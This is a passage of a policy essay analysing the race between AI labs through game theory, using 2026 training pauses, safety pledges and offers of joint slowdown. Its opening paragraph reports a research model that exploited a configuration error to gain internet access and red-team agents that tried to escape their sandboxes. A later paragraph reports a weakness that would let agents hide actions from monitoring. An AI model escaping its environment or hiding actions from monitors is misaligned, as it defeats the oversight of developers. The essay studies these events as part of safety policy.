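Two companies interrupted their most advanced training in late 2026, which gives some direct evidence on the safety–speed trade-off. In September, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. Training resumed on October 1 (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026) after an 11-day pause (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). Two months later, OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that the pause came "at a real competitive cost", but it gave no figure.

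Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. According to a passage StanislavKrym quotes, the company wanted better alignment and better protection for the model's weights, the numbers someone would need to copy it. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close. If a lead is typically about three months, a six-week delay uses up nearly half of it, and an 11-day pause uses up about an eighth.

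Anthropic probably lost less time than this. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research, which Amodei expected to make up for some of the lost time. But the company also moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety and security teams, with more than 100 other employees to follow, and that may slow it for longer than the delay does.

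Some of the work also protects Anthropic's competitive position, because better security helps to stop a rival from stealing the weights and catching up at once, as well as preventing misuse. This supports Miles Brundage's doubt that safety and capability trade off neatly. The pauses show that some precautions take time that developers would rather spend on training, but not how much speed a developer gains by skipping precautions in general, which is what the capability weight, μ, measures.

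They also don't show which game the companies are in. A firm might pause alone because it is comfortably ahead, because it thinks the risk of disaster is high enough to justify slowing down even if a rival keeps racing, or because a theft or an escaped model would hurt it more than it would hurt its competitors.

### What rivals can see

A rival can test a released model but has little way of knowing what a company is using internally. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, recounts that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and that Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a four-month delay in releasing an internal model is long enough to undermine pacing if the hazard is only just high enough to make pacing worthwhile.

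Pauses are hard to see too. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see the day it starts. The one piece of supporting evidence is that Anthropic had already told investors, in the prospectus for its stock market listing, that it was delaying a training run by more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so Tech Trenches accepts that the company moved something, but notes that only Anthropic can say when its safety work is good enough to resume.

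OpenAI says it makes consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. It has begun to publish its models' progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a step towards a shared measure of capability. A shared measure would help rivals judge who is ahead, but not how careful each lab is being.

Outside evaluators inside the companies could narrow the gap, and Anthropic has begun to work with some. In a pilot review at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found a weakness in the company's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, The Straits Times reports. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, though the evaluators had not verified this. Even the models' assumption that a rival knows its own precautions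 may therefore be optimistic.

Governments would find it harder still to watch each other. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the same volume as Mueller, argue that civilian and military uses of AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would need intrusive access to a country's military and economic secrets. Sarah Kreps thinks a faster and more transparent race might be more stable, because it would shorten the period in which states guess at each other's capabilities. Brundage replies that speed is itself dangerous, because rivals cut corners to achieve it. They are partly discussing different risks, since Kreps worries mainly about miscalculation between states and Brundage also worries about accidents.

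### Who decides, and how dangerous they think it is

The models give each rival a single set of preferences, but people within real companies disagree about whether to continue the race. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprinted Axios article, reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their most powerful internal AI models could no longer be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones.

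Such disagreement can change what a company does. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that when Anthropic hires people who chose it for a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is his account of his own strategy, but if researchers do prefer careful employers, some precautions help a company compete, and a model with a single payoff for finishing first leaves this out.

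People who take the danger seriously also disagree about its size. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small. He calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build the technology first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues on behalf of the AI Futures Project that making the risk very low would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by negotiations. Development would resume only if the talks failed, and then as slowly as the United States could manage without losing. He would start with restraint and decide whether to continue it based on what the rival does, much like the conditionally safe developers in Han and colleagues' model.

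The American government has mostly leaned the other way. Arbel and Tokson quote Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists pushback from President Trump, competition and the companies' need for profit among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. A model whose two players are the United States and China leaves out this conflict.

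### Offers to stop if the others stop

Demis Hassabis gave conditional support for a pause at Davos in January 2026. Sam Altman made a similar offer in September, telling OpenAI's staff that the company was open to slowing down alongside other leading labs, according to Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report.

Such an offer might mean that a company would sign a binding agreement that stopped everybody, which it would do in a prisoner's dilemma as well as in a stag hunt. Or it might mean that the company would stop once it knew the others had stopped, even if nothing prevented it from continuing. That points to a stag hunt, because in a prisoner's dilemma the best reply to a restrained rival is to race. Hassabis's condition was knowing that every competitor would pause, which sounds more like the second meaning. Amodei's reply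 at Davos, that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to achieve, fits either game.

An offer of restraint can't prove which game the companies are in, because a company that intended to keep racing would also gain from making it. In the earlier worked example, a side that races gains 4.25 by persuading its rival to hold back when the race is a stag hunt (at a 15 percent risk of disaster), and 4.75 when it is a prisoner's dilemma (at 5 percent).

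Anthropic's written commitments are a little more informative than remarks on stage. The company had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge, and under the new policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead. Because this condition depends on the size of Anthropic's lead, it differs from an offer to stop if rivals do. It is closer to Armstrong and colleagues' race with public capabilities, in which the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows.

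In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing the whole frontier. Such tools would help make a slowdown possible, but employees can't commit their employers to one. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, said that the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination, and in a stag hunt that reassurance is useful even without a commitment.

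By September, the leaders of the four biggest labs had also publicly endorsed a slower pace, all within nine hours of one another, as *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports. If each had only been waiting to hear that the others agreed, a joint slowdown might have followed. Eleven weeks later, there were no new laws and no real enforcement, according to Ya Libnan. The labs had signed only the voluntary White House Accord, which Gan expects to leave the pace unchanged. The companies could be in a prisoner's dilemma. They could also be in a stag hunt but not trust one another or be unable to check one another's compliance, or they could be worried about rivals who made no promise, such as Chinese labs.

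Comparing what a company does alone with what it asks of everyone gives a rough idea of how much of its restraint depends on others doing the same. Anthropic has said it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next. Anthropic's wait is about a sixth to a quarter of what it would accept under a common rule, and a firm in either game might behave this way.

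A firm might also call for regulation because it wants protection from smaller competitors. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, because large labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance more easily than small ones. The objection is somewhat persuasive for audits and paperwork, but a rule that only delays frontier models would mainly affect the companies that build them.

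Actions that require a company to give something up are better evidence than any of these statements. Anthropic's six-week delay did not depend on a promise from anybody else, so the company was willing to give up at least some speed on its own. But Anthropic had recently claimed a lead of several months, and in the models a leader can already be more careful than its pursuers. A stronger test would be whether a company slows down when it is level or behind, after outside evaluators have confirmed that its rivals have slowed.

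### When the rival turned out not to be racing

The American atomic bomb project is close to a test of what happens when one side learns that the other has effectively stopped. The project grew out of fear that Germany would build a bomb first. In November 1944 the Alsos mission, an intelligence unit that followed the Allied armies through Europe, found German physicists' papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no bomb and was not close to building one. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left the project soon afterwards because its original purpose was gone. Almost all of his colleagues stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States tested its first bomb in July.

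The United States had never offered to stop if Germany did, so it broke no promise. The case also differed from a stag hunt because, by then, the physicists thought the shared disaster, a chain reaction in the atmosphere, was extremely unlikely. When the risk is that low, a side prefers to go ahead even if its rival has given up. The bomb also offered gains in the war against Japan and in the coming rivalry with the Soviet Union.

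In *Racing to Ruin*, the last firm still developing stops only when the danger outweighs what it can gain by continuing alone. An AI company would similarly have customers and investors to satisfy even if all its rivals stopped. Proof that they had stopped would remove one reason to hurry, but to stop, the company would also have to believe that continuing was dangerous for itself.
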